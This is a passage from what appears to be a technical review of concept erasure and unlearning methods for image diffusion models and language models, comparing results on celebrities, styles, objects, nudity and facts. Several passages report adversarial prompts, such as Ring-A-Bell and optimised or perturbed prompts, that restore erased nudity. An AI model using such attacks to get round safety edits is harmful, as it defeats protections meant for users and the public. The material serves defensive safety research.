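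All seven methods passed the ordinary test, with the concept recognisable in fewer than 5% of images when the prompt named it, but they differed clearly on the other tests. UCE and ESD left traces on almost every test, which suggests avoidance rather than erasure. Gradient ascent left among the fewest traces, although it is the simplest form of the prompt-response objective. This counts against the claim that such an objective can only hide a concept. In language models, too, the effects of gradient ascent spread furthest beyond its training prompts. It again did considerable damage to unrelated concepts, which the model drew recognisably in 52% of images after gradient ascent, compared with 75% after UCE.

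The two versions of ESD use the same loss but train different layers. ESD-u, which trains the layers outside cross-attention, left fewer traces across the tests than ESD-x, though it still left many. So the choice of parameters, as well as the objective, matters for how thoroughly an edit removes a concept, as it did when researchers compared LoRA with full training in language models.

Lu and colleagues also found that success on one test poorly predicted success on another. Some methods that seemed thorough on one measure left clear traces of the concept on another, and even gradient ascent failed in individual cases. Their two categories are better understood as ends of a scale than as separate groups.

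Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how easily models regain the ability to draw erased concepts. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles. A classifier recognised the objects in 75% of the original model's images, in 0.5% after ESD and in 11% on average after UCE. UCE plainly failed on some objects. Golf balls, for example, still appeared in 69% of images when the prompt named them. After a little further training, both edited models recovered much of their ability to draw the erased objects and styles. Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppressed the concepts without removing them.

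That conclusion requires testing whether the edited model learns faster than a retain-only one, and the study does not include that comparison. A model that had never learned to draw a tench could also learn to do so from further training. Some results suggest new learning as well as recovery. For several painters, the retrained model's images matched the description of the style much more closely than the original model's images had, and recovering the original ability could not produce that improvement.

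Together, the three studies are good evidence that UCE and ESD suppress concepts rather than erase them, since traces remained under several quite different tests. They are less conclusive about methods that change the model more heavily.

### The age of the models

All the edited models in these studies are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, which came out between August and December 2022. Researchers keep using them partly to compare new results with old ones, which is the reason Saha and colleagues give for choosing version 1.4. They repeated their tests on the other two versions and got similar results. With RECE, for example, the objects that were supposed to be erased still appeared in 22% to 23% of images on all three. But the three versions are closely related, so this agreement is weak evidence about newer designs.

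Newer image models often use both a different denoiser and a different text encoder. The original ESD does not work on Stable Diffusion 3, and erasure with an adapted version may spread to other prompts more or less than it did with the original.

Better text encoders could also make indirect prompts a bigger problem. Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely draws the right celebrity from a description, and version 1.5 produces far less unsafe content when prompted in languages other than English. These limits stop many indirect prompts from working even when an edit doesn't cover them. If a newer model could recognise a singer from an account of her career, an edit that changed only its response to her name would leave more prompts that still produce her face.

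## What counts as a concept and what a reference set must contain

Someone has to decide which descriptions, subclasses and translations belong to a concept before a developer can make an edit cover them. Researchers have drawn that boundary using a keyword, a set of facts, a detector that examines outputs, or the harm that a use of the knowledge would do.

### Four definitions

Most of the image edits described so far rely on a keyword. The concept is then everything the model produces when a chosen word or phrase *w* occurs in the prompt, which is the set of prompt-output pairs

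$$\{(x,y) : w \text{ occurs in } x\}.$$

Defining a concept by the images a model produces for its name leaves out images from prompts that avoid the name, and it includes details that aren't part of the concept. Pham and colleagues point out that a model asked for Barack Obama may add a business suit or an American flag. Training that pulls the whole picture towards an anchor treats the suit and the flag as part of Obama.

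Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define a concept by facts instead. They write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). Together the triplets form a knowledge graph, in which people and things are nodes and relations are the links between them. The concept is the set *U* of all triplets that have the target as subject or object, in other words its node and every link attached to it. Let *g* be a function that extracts the triplets from a text, and let *M*(*x*) be the model's answer to the prompt *x*. For every prompt *x* and every triplet *t* in *U*, they require that

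$$t \notin g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; t \notin g(x + M(x)),$$

where *x* + *M*(*x*) is the prompt followed by the answer. The model must not complete a fact about the target unless the prompt already stated it. Answering "Harry Potter" to "Who defeated Voldemort?" breaks the rule. For a model that samples its answers, the rule would have to be that such completions are improbable.

Nobody can check this for every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues use two tests. In node unlearning, the prompt gives facts about the target, and the model must not supply the target's name. In edge unlearning, the prompt gives the target's name and a relation, and the model must not supply what that relation links the target to.

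A detector ignores the prompt and examines only the output. If a classifier gives the probability *p*(*c* | *y*) that an output *y* shows the concept *c*, the concept is the set of outputs for which that probability exceeds some threshold. George and colleagues use a similarity score from CLIP in place of a probability. They describe the target in *M* short phrases $q_i$, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and average how closely the image matches them:

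$$s(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(y),\,\mathrm{CLIP}(q_i)\big).$$

An image counts as showing the concept only if its score *s*(*y*) is above a threshold τ. The energy function, which turns this score into a training penalty, is zero below τ, so images that only faintly resemble the target incur no penalty.

Safety requests often concern how people use knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) calls a concept dual-use if it has both harmful and harmless uses, as chemical synthesis and cybersecurity do. For these concepts, the model should lose only the answers that help someone cause harm. No formula identifies those answers, so Kale and Harris rely on a language model's labels and human checks.

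### Three test cases

Vincent van Gogh learned from the Impressionists, and his pictures share their bright colours and visible brushwork. A developer who removes his style should leave theirs intact. A keyword distinguishes the artists by name but not by style, so it misses prompts such as "starry night painting". With the knowledge graph, a developer can separate them in text by removing the links between Van Gogh and Impressionism and keeping those between Impressionism and Monet. This method doesn't carry over to painting styles, because a style is not a fact with a subject and an object.

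A detector can judge brushwork only by degree. A low threshold will flag some Monets, and a high one will miss loose imitations of Van Gogh. *ICED* (2026) analyses the same difficulty inside a model, representing an image as a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept in a dictionary. Removing one direction affects other concepts to the extent that they overlap with it. A definition based on harm hardly applies to Van Gogh, who died in 1890, but for a living illustrator it could separate imitating her work from describing it.

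Suppose a user asks for "a round yellow mouse with red cheeks and a tail like a lightning bolt". A keyword misses this prompt because it doesn't contain the word "Pikachu". A detector easily catches the result because it checks the image, not the prompt. The knowledge graph would stop a language model from answering "Pikachu" to the same description, but applying it to images would require a way to extract triplets from them. Harm depends on what the user does with the image, since the same prompt and image can lead to a child's birthday card or a counterfeit T-shirt.

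Stephen King is a harder case when he is identified only by his novels. A keyword misses "Who wrote *Carrie*?", but the knowledge graph covers it through the triplet (Stephen King, wrote, *Carrie*), and a detector would recognise the answer "Stephen King". If the question is "In which US state was the author of *Carrie* born?", the answer is "Maine", and a detector would need the question as well as the answer to make the connection to King. The knowledge graph is also unreliable here. Because the text never names King, whether *g* finds the triplet (Stephen King, born in, Maine) depends on whether it identifies the author as him. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only facts one link away from the target. The definition also leaves out procedures, such as how to make a bomb.

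The best definition therefore depends on the request. A detector suits a character or a style, a knowledge graph suits facts about a person, and a definition based on use suits a hazardous skill. A single keyword is too narrow in all three test cases, but it is an obvious first item in a longer list.

### What a reference set is

Training and testing need examples of a concept as well as a definition. A reference set is a varied collection of prompts, texts or images that together illustrate the concept. For Van Gogh, it might include prompts that name him, descriptions of swirling night skies, titles of his paintings and pictures in his style. These items need not come from the original training data, unlike those in the forget set used to define exact unlearning.

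For the same request, the retain set would hold what the model should keep, such as Monet's water lilies and ordinary photographs, and the anchor would be the substitute, perhaps a painting in no particular style. The retain-only model is a separate model trained without the work to be erased, rather than a set of examples.

The failures in earlier experiments indicate which kinds of variety a reference set needs.

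| Variety | Example | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Stephen King" and "the author of *Carrie*" | Descriptions bring back what the name no longer does |
| Task format | Direct question, multiple choice, gap to fill | The model refuses one type of question and answers another |
| Context | A style named alone or within a longer scene | A longer prompt weakens the edit |
| Subclass | "Vehicle", "car" and "red car" | The general word stops working but its members do not |
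| Language | English, or Hindi in two scripts | A translated question still gets the answer |
| Form of output | "1947", the letter of an option, digits spelled out | The model avoids one string but gives the same information in another |

For facts, the reference set should also include wording in both directions, from a person's name to the facts and from the facts to the name. When Yamashita and colleagues trained Mistral-7B only on sentences in the name-to-facts direction, it still supplied 80% of the names it had known, but only 24% of the facts. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) builds its question set for language models from the original questions, variants for each type of fact, and paraphrases.

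An image model's output also depends on the starting noise. With the same prompt, an edit may suppress a concept for one noise sample and fail for another. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that tests with fixed noise can miss such failures.

These kinds of variety multiply. Ten wordings, four formats, ten contexts and six languages already give 2,400 prompts for one fact. A developer has to choose some of them and rely on forgetting to spread to the rest.

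### Why near-copies add little

The useful measure of a reference set is how much of the concept lies close to at least one of its examples. If *u* is a random expression of the concept, *d* a measure of distance and ρ the distance over which forgetting spreads, the coverage of a set *R* is

$$\mathrm{cov}(R) = \Pr_u\Big[\min_{r\in R} d(u,r) \le \rho\Big].$$

Suppose users ask for a concept in ten equally common ways, and training on one way affects only that one. Four requests made in different ways then cover 40% of the concept, while a thousand near-copies of a single request cover 10%, because each copy after the first adds almost no coverage.

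*You Can't Have It Both Ways* reports the same pattern in a diffusion model. To study entanglement, the paper collects the model's internal activations for a target such as "horse" and counts how many lie close to those for related words. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the horse samples. Adding "pony", "stallion", "donkey", "foal", "zebra" and "mule" raises this only to 81%, because they mostly cover the same samples. For "castle", six related words cover 5% to 12% each but 27% together, because they represent different types of building.

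Random sampling does not guarantee coverage either, because it can miss rare expressions. If one way of asking makes up 1% of a large collection, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Small random samples did work well on the WMDP biology questions, but the texts shared keywords, so they may have covered much of the same material.

The distance has to reflect how the model responds. Unlearning a Hindi question in one script can have almost no effect on the same question in another script, even though a reader would consider the two nearly identical. Gradient similarity would be a better measure than similarity of wording because it predicts how much a training step on one example affects others.

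Yamashita and colleagues give some direct evidence on the effect of wider coverage. They asked each model to list facts about a person, then trained it to forget those facts. With open-ended requests, the lists covered 38% of the test facts that Mistral knew and 43% of those that Llama knew. Asking about one relation at a time, such as "place of birth", raised coverage to 88% and 87%. Both versions of the method passed the node and edge tests completely, so forgetting had spread well beyond the listed facts.

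The advantage of wider coverage was that the models retained more facts about other people. Mistral's accuracy on those facts was 89% with the fuller lists and 84% with the shorter ones, and Llama's was 86% and 70%. One possible reason is that training can be less aggressive when it addresses most of the facts directly. However, the method needs a list of relations in advance, which is easier to draw up for people than for most other concepts.

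### Selecting data to forget a distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, study a related question about training data. They ask how few samples a developer can delete and still remove the influence of a whole domain, such as toxic comments. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of the unwanted data, $p_2$ that of the data to keep, and *p* the distribution fitted to what remains. They require

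$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p) \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2\,\|\,p) \le \varepsilon.$$

A large α means *p* describes the unwanted data badly, and a small ε means it still describes the wanted data well. If *p* equals $p_2$, then ε is 0 and α is $K = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$. To forget more than that, a developer has to accept a *p* that describes the wanted data less well.

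Normal distributions with equal variance make the trade-off explicit. The KL divergence between two of them is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so the best option is to move the mean of *p* past that of $p_2$, directly away from $p_1$. This gives

$$\alpha = \big(\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2.$$

With *K* = 2, raising α from 2 to 4 results in an ε of about 0.34. When the two distributions are similar, as Van Gogh's and Impressionist paintings may be, *K* is small and even modest values of α result in a nonzero ε.

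Allouah and colleagues rank the unwanted samples by their distance from the average of the wanted ones and delete the most distant first. In a simulation with two heavily overlapping normal distributions, deleting 18% of the unwanted samples this way achieved half the effect of deleting them all, while random deletion required 65%. The advantage over random deletion was smaller on real data. To halve an image classifier's accuracy on cats, they had to delete half of the cat pictures with a version of this rule, or 80% at random. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 82%. A classifier's ability to recognise profane comments barely changed until about 80% of them were deleted.

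Deleting the most typical unwanted samples worked poorly. When two distributions overlap, typical members of one are often hard to tell from members of the other. This suggests that a reference set should contain examples that distinguish the concept from neighbouring concepts, such as one of Van Gogh's swirling skies rather than an ordinary wheat field.

That lesson carries over only loosely. The experiments delete data and train classifiers, and a generator trained on the remaining half of the cat pictures could presumably still draw a cat. The ranking also doesn't favor varied samples, so it could select many similar outliers. Someone must also have already identified the unwanted data, which is often the hard part with a concept. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) restates the definition in terms of hypothesis tests and extends the results to higher dimensions and some other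 distributions, but it too concerns which samples to remove.

### A proposal for a minimal covering set

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, proposes to look for coverage directly. The thesis presents this as future work, with no experiments. Suppose the concept occupies a region Ω of the model's embedding space, and each candidate group of examples $S_i$ covers part of it. The aim is to find the smallest collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups that covers the whole region:

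$$\min |\mathcal{C}| \quad\text{such that}\quad \bigcup_{S\in\mathcal{C}} S = \Omega.$$

For Harry Potter, a developer would start with passages from the books and find the neurons and layers most responsible for producing related text. The developer would then stimulate those neurons and layers while giving the model random partial prompts, so that it writes many more examples. Finally, filters would remove text that is garbled or too far from the original passages.

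For each remaining example, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny would estimate the probability that switching off the relevant activations stops the model from producing the content, and the probability that switching them on is enough to produce it. A greedy algorithm would use these scores to choose among the examples, adding the one that contributes the most new coverage at each step. It would pass over near-copies because they contribute almost nothing. For a fixed number of examples, this kind of algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

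The guarantee is only as reliable as its measure of coverage, which nobody has tested. The distance filter could also work against the aim by excluding oblique requests, which existing edits tend to miss. For example, a riddle about a boy with a scar may lie far from any passage in the books.

### Examples just outside the concept

Erasing a concept with a thorough reference set can also damage nearby concepts. Pham and colleagues added varied prompts to ESD without protecting the contexts those prompts contained. When they erased five objects, the erasure success rate rose from 89% to 99%, but the model's accuracy in drawing other objects fell from 47% to 35%. Similarly, training a model to forget a man using many pictures of him waving can also make it forget waving. A varied reference set therefore needs a retain set with similar contexts but without the target.

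The most informative examples to keep are near misses. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) considers targets that combine two attributes, such as dogs in a cartoon style. Cartoon flowers and ink drawings of dogs each share one attribute with the target, and the model should still be able to draw both.

ConceptGuard applies this idea to dual-use knowledge. Kale and Harris started with harmful requests and answers that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-5 labelled the concept behind each one, then wrote a harmless request and answer about the same concept, with a similar length and structure. Two annotators checked samples of the labels and the harmless versions. The benchmark contains 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts. The most common are cybersecurity (302 pairs) and social engineering (219). It excludes topics with no innocent use, such as bioterrorism.

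Kale and Harris trained models on both halves and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. GPT-5.4 rated how harmful the answers to harmful requests were, and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were. For a model *f* and a concept *c*, the separation is

$$\mathrm{Sep}(f,c) = \mathrm{Help}_c(f) - \mathrm{Harm}_c(f).$$

The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. UNDIAL trains a model on its own outputs after lowering the probability of the harmful tokens. The refusal-trained model learned from the harmless pairs and from refusals to all the harmful prompts.

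| Model | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal-trained | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Retain-only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model almost harmless, but mostly by making it unhelpful. RMU kept more of the helpful answers and achieved half the separation of the retain-only model. Its separation improved with Qwen model size, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. A smaller forget set changed the scores only slightly.

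Some concepts were much harder to separate than others, but which ones were hardest varied by model. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods in Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a boundary one model learns easily will be easy for another.

GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answer in each pair and GPT-5 wrote the harmless one, so a model could learn to separate them partly by style. Kale and Harris also derived the test questions from the training answers, which makes the test easier than one with new requests. None of the four methods uses the pairing in training; each applies one loss to the harmful examples and another to the harmless ones. A method that trained on the difference within each pair might separate the two kinds of example better.

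## Training on a diverse reference set

Pham and colleagues' method, Diversified Unlearning, places the target concept in many everyday contexts. It pairs each training prompt with one that has the same context but not the target, and trains on the difference between the two. Because the method is an add-on to existing image unlearning methods, they could test each of those with and without it.

### The same context on both sides

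Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the actor Henry Cavill. A keyword method trains the model to treat "Henry Cavill" as an anchor such as "a man". Plain prompt augmentation adds variety only on the target's side, so "Henry Cavill waving" and "Henry Cavill running" both become "a man". In Diversified Unlearning, "Henry Cavill waving" becomes "a man waving". For a context *k*, a target *e* and an anchor *a*, the loss is

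$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, k{+}e, t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, k{+}a, t)\rVert^2 + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,p,t)\rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the model's behaviour unchanged on a list of other prompts *p*. The switch δ is 1 if the original method has such a term and 0 otherwise.

To see why the shared context matters, suppose that the noise prediction is the sum of a context part and a subject part, *h*(*k*) + *g*(*e*). Under plain augmentation, the prediction has to change by *g*(*a*) − *g*(*e*) − *h*(*k*), which removes the context along with the actor. When the target also includes the context, *h*(*k*) cancels, and the required change is *g*(*a*) − *g*(*e*) in every context. This is a simplification, because a context also affects how the subject looks.

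Kumari and colleagues had already used such pairs in 2023, when they replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in 200 captions. Pham and colleagues add the pairing to methods that normally train on a keyword, and also measure the effect of variety without the pairing.

They had GPT-4o or GPT-5 write the contexts, then used a recognition model to discard prompts whose images did not clearly show the target. Most versions of the method train on 20 prompts per concept. In the main test of pairing, they erased five objects at once from Stable Diffusion: cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns. An image classifier then checked 2,500 images of these objects and a separate set of five other objects, such as golf balls and chain saws.

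The table gives results for the classifier's first guess. Erasure is the share of images in which that guess was not the erased object, and preservation is the share in which it correctly identified an object the model should have kept. AP is a method that also searches for concepts to protect.

| Method | Erasure | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.891 | 0.470 |
| ESD with plain augmentation | 0.987 | 0.350 |
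| ESD with paired contexts | 0.954 | 0.730 |
| AP | 0.922 | 0.606 |
| AP with plain augmentation | 0.982 | 0.454 |
| AP with paired contexts | 0.942 | 0.741 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| AdvUnlearn with paired contexts | 0.988 | 0.732 |

As with ESD, variety alone made AP better at erasing the targets but worse at drawing other objects. With shared contexts, ESD and AP still erased more than their keyword versions, and preservation came much closer to the unedited model's 0.824. Pairing also greatly improved preservation for AdvUnlearn, which trains on adversarial prompts, but reduced erasure by about one percentage point.

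Checking only the classifier's first guess is a lenient test of erasure, since even the unedited model scores 0.880 for erasing cassette players. A stricter test requires the object to be missing from the first five guesses. On that test, ESD scores 0.754, paired contexts 0.821 and plain augmentation 0.958. Paired contexts therefore left traces of the objects in 18% of images, compared with 4% for plain augmentation. A developer who cares much more about erasure than about preserving other objects might still prefer plain augmentation.

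Pairing did not protect the other objects in every method. With AGE, which searches for a suitable anchor, pairing raised first-guess erasure from 0.798 to 0.988 but lowered preservation from 0.772 to 0.574. With ACE, preservation fell from 0.605 to 0.436. The paper does not compare pairing with plain augmentation for these two methods, so pairing may still have been the better way to add variety.

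The method is most useful when the target always appears as part of something else. For example, a company's logo appears on phones or food packaging, which the model should still be able to draw. When Pham and colleagues erased Apple's brand with ESD, using paired contexts instead of the keyword cut the brand's presence from 16% to 9% and raised the similarity of the rest of the picture from 70% to 79%. For McDonald's, both versions removed the brand completely, but similarity was only 18% with the keyword and 32% with paired contexts.

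Erasure improved less for painters' styles. The training prompts asked for subjects such as a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan. Pham and colleagues suspect that the model shows her style only weakly in subjects she never painted, which would leave little for training to remove.

### How many contexts, and how complex

A few contexts were enough to erase a single celebrity. Pham and colleagues had a vision-language model score each image's resemblance to a reference photo, then converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. After ESD had erased Henry Cavill by keyword, his average score was 8.20. Training on five paired prompts reduced it to 0.35, and 20 or 50 prompts reduced it to 0.05. The prompts are similar, all showing him doing something simple, so adding more probably covered little that was new.

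Longer prompts helped only up to a point. Scenes with the actor and two other elements, such as a man and a bookshelf, gave the best balance. Erasure got worse with more complex scenes, such as Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt, because the actor makes up less of what the model has to predict and the signal for removing him is weaker. A developer who wants a reference set to cover complex requests therefore can't simply train on the most complex ones.

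### Mixing embeddings

Attention edits such as UCE need a different approach, because the embeddings they redirect already contain some of the context. Redirecting "Henry Cavill waving" could therefore erase some of the waving too. Pham and colleagues instead mix the target's embedding *e* with those of related phrases, such as "a man" or "an actor":

$$\tilde e = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\in C}\big(\alpha e + (1-\alpha)k\big) = \alpha e + (1-\alpha)\bar k,$$

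where $\bar k$ is the average of the related embeddings. The mixing applies only to the tokens of the target's name. UCE then maps $\tilde e$ to the anchor, and the related phrases join the list of concepts to preserve.

Pham and colleagues set α to 0.999, so the mixed embedding is almost identical to the original. Averaging also reduces all the related phrases to one point, which provides much less variety than 20 different prompts. Most of any benefit could come from the longer list of preserved concepts.

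In the test on ten celebrities, mixing lowered the targets' resemblance score from 4.48 to 2.83. Images of other celebrities became more similar to the original model's, but their faces became harder to recognise, with the resemblance score falling from 31.42 to 24.40. With more mixing, at α = 0.8, the score for other celebrities fell to 10.07.

Random noise did better than related phrases. Mixed in at the same strength, it gave almost the same erasure score (2.85) and raised the score for other celebrities to 36.95, higher than under ordinary UCE. Pham and colleagues suggest that related phrases are themselves entangled with other concepts and noise is not, but they caution against generalising from one experiment. The result is still evidence against the idea that the added contexts protect other concepts through their meaning in this version of the method.

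### Prompts unlike the training prompts

Every prompt in the five-object test names the object, and each version did better on prompts like its own training data. When the prompt contained little more than the name, keyword ESD kept the object out of the classifier's top five guesses in 93% of images, compared with 69% for the paired version. When the prompt placed the object in a scene, as the paired version's training prompts did, the figures were 64% for keyword ESD and 86% for the paired version. The paired version also did better on prompts for close-up, mid-range and distant views, which its training prompts did not specify. Its erasure therefore spread to other kinds of prompts, but only ones that contained the name.

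A test on the video game character Mario goes further by including a group of prompts that describe a stocky plumber with a red hat, a moustache and blue overalls, without using his name. The table shows Mario's resemblance score, first for the keyword version and then for the diversified one.

| Method | Little more than his name | Named with another character | Described without his name |
|---|---|---|---|
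| UCE | 9.63 → 8.38 | 17.25 → 33.13 | 77.25 → 84.63 |
| ESD | 9.75 → 0.50 | 17.88 → 6.00 | 48.50 → 59.13 |
| AP | 6.13 → 3.25 | 15.13 → 5.13 | 38.13 → 33.75 |
| AGE | 7.38 → 3.88 | 11.88 → 6.88 | 15.38 → 9.38 |
| ACE | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.38 → 5.25 |

Diversified training helped AP and AGE on the description but made UCE, ESD and ACE worse. UCE may have done worse because its related phrases included "plumber", so the edit also preserved that concept, and the description calls Mario a plumber. For the other methods, the training prompts varied what Mario was doing but always named him, so these methods did not train directly on descriptions. The test also relies on variations of a single description, which mentions Nintendo.

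Results were better for nudity. The training prompts were short phrases such as "nudity portrait", and the test used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. The unedited model's images contained 743 exposed body parts. Diversified training lowered the count for all five methods, for example from 377 to 212 with ESD and from 355 to 172 with AP. Image quality on everyday captions hardly changed. This is the paper's best evidence that a more varied training set helps with prompts written independently of it.

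Results were less consistent for prompts designed as attacks. Ring-A-Bell searches for text whose embeddings resemble those of unsafe prompts. On one of its sets, nudity appeared in 61% of images after keyword ESD and 29% after the diversified version, but with AGE, diversifying raised the rate from 33% to 40%. Across all the tests, which covered five methods and five kinds of target, the diversified versions did better in 37 of 50 comparisons, tied in six and did worse in seven. Most of those tests used prompts that named the concept, so the tally is stronger evidence about varied settings than about varied ways of asking.

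### Pairs of images

In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) used pairs of images, rather than prompts, to show a model what to keep. They argued that nudity has too many synonyms and indirect expressions to list, so training should act on the images the model generates. But an unsafe image on its own doesn't show which part of it to forget. A model that learns to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest may also forget women and forests.

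Direct Unlearning Optimization, or DUO, therefore pairs each unsafe image with a safe one. Park and colleagues make the safe image with a technique called SDEdit. They add enough noise to the unsafe image to blur the details but not the overall layout, then remove the noise while steering the model away from "naked" and, where possible, towards "dressed". This produces a similar scene without the nudity, whereas only changing "naked" to "dressed" in the prompt often changes the background too.

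The training loss is a version of DPO for diffusion models. Let Δ(*x*) be the amount by which training has increased the model's prediction error on an image *x*:

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2.$$

For a safe image $x^+$ and its unsafe partner $x^-$, DUO minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^+) - \Delta(x^-)]\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert^2.$$

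The first term falls when the error on the unsafe image grows more than the error on the safe one. Features the two images share, such as the forest, affect both errors similarly and largely cancel out, much as a shared context does in Diversified Unlearning.

As with DPO for text, the model could lower the first term while getting worse at both images, as long as it got worse faster at the unsafe one. The second term limits this damage by keeping the prediction for pure noise, $x_T$, close to the original. When Park and colleagues left it out and trained aggressively, images of everyday scenes became unrecognisable. They applied the second term only to pure noise because protecting less noisy images could also have protected the nudity.

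Violence needed a broader reference set. Park and colleagues found it hard to remove with one small trained module, so they split the concept into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a module for each, and merged the four modules.

DUO has no list of prompts to overfit, because its loss contains no text prompt and training leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. Park and colleagues attacked it with Ring-A-Bell, with slightly altered words that slip past a filter, and with a new token whose embedding the attacker learns from the edited model. DUO blocked nudity in almost 90% of attempts of each kind, and clearly outperformed ESD and UCE at similar levels of damage to other images. It was less successful against violence.

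*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the designers of NPO) later found much weaker results for DUO. On 931 sexual prompts from I2P, DUO removed only 56% of the nudity that a detector had found in the original model's images, compared with 88% for ESD. Prompts optimised by an attacker still got through DUO 98% of the time. The two papers used different attacks and detection rules, and the later one presents a competing method, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that DUO's success depends heavily on its settings or on the type of attack. Training on images removes the dependence on listed prompts, but the set of images can still be too narrow.

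### Reworded prompts and noisy embeddings

Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), a competing method, uses a loss similar to ESD's but varies the prompt. A language model writes about ten templates for mentioning the target. Training also adds random characters to the start or end of a prompt, shuffles its words, removes inessential words and adds random noise to its embedding. These variations are meant to cover a continuous neighbourhood around the target in the embedding space, like the region that Pham and colleagues found when they added noise to unedited embeddings.

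Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this augmentation by training KSCU without it. On the nudity prompts from I2P, KSCU removed 96.5% of the detected nudity with augmentation and 92.5% without. Optimised attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time with augmentation and 51.8% without. FID on everyday captions was 14.1 with augmentation and 14.5 without, so augmentation did not visibly harm general image quality.

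This seems to conflict with the five-object test, in which plain augmentation damaged other objects. One possible reason is that shuffled words and random characters add little new scenery to the prompt, so there is less context to erase by mistake. KSCU also trains only on the last 70% of the denoising steps, after the model has settled the broad layout of the image. The tests differ too, since the five-object test checked specific objects, while FID on everyday captions may miss damage to closely related concepts, such as people in swimwear.

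For nudity, the test prompts differ from the training prompts, since neither I2P nor the attacks follow KSCU's templates. Augmentation gave a modest gain, but the comparison removed every kind of augmentation at once, so it doesn't show which kinds matter. Random embedding noise may contribute little, since a noisy target behaves much like the listed one, at least for a UCE edit.

The tests on object classes and styles used only the prompt template "A {class} image in {theme} style". KSCU erased all ten styles completely but succeeded on only 70% of class images. Because every prompt named the target, these results don't show whether rewording helped.

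### Letting a language model list what it knows

The developer of a language model can ask the model itself for a reference set. Yamashita and colleagues define a concept as a set of facts linked to a name, and they build their reference set in two parts based on this definition.

The first part consists of facts. A prompt asks the model for knowledge triplets about the target, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). The original model checks each triplet, and a program turns the valid ones into short sentences, each split into a name and a fact. The second part consists of longer explanations, which the original model writes in response to "Tell me about Harry Potter." With gradient ascent, training alternates between two losses:

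$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \log p_\theta(\text{fact}\mid\text{name}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \log p_\theta(\text{explanation}).$$

An NPO version uses the bounded loss for both. Each training round uses newly requested triplets, so the list reflects what the model can still recall. The explanations stay fixed, which makes training more stable.

This is still a prompt-response objective, since it lowers the probability of listed text, and the improvement comes from using a better list. Yamashita and colleagues tested it by unlearning 30 real people and compared it with gradient ascent and NPO on the same people's Wikipedia text. The table shows accuracy after unlearning, as a percentage of the names and facts the model knew beforehand.

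| Model and method | Target's name | Target's facts | Other names | Other people's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Mistral, NPO on Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 31.4 |
| Mistral, own triplets and explanations (NPO) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 84.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama, NPO on Wikipedia text | 3.7 | 19.8 | 18.7 | 61.1 |
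| Llama, own triplets and explanations (NPO) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 76.8 |

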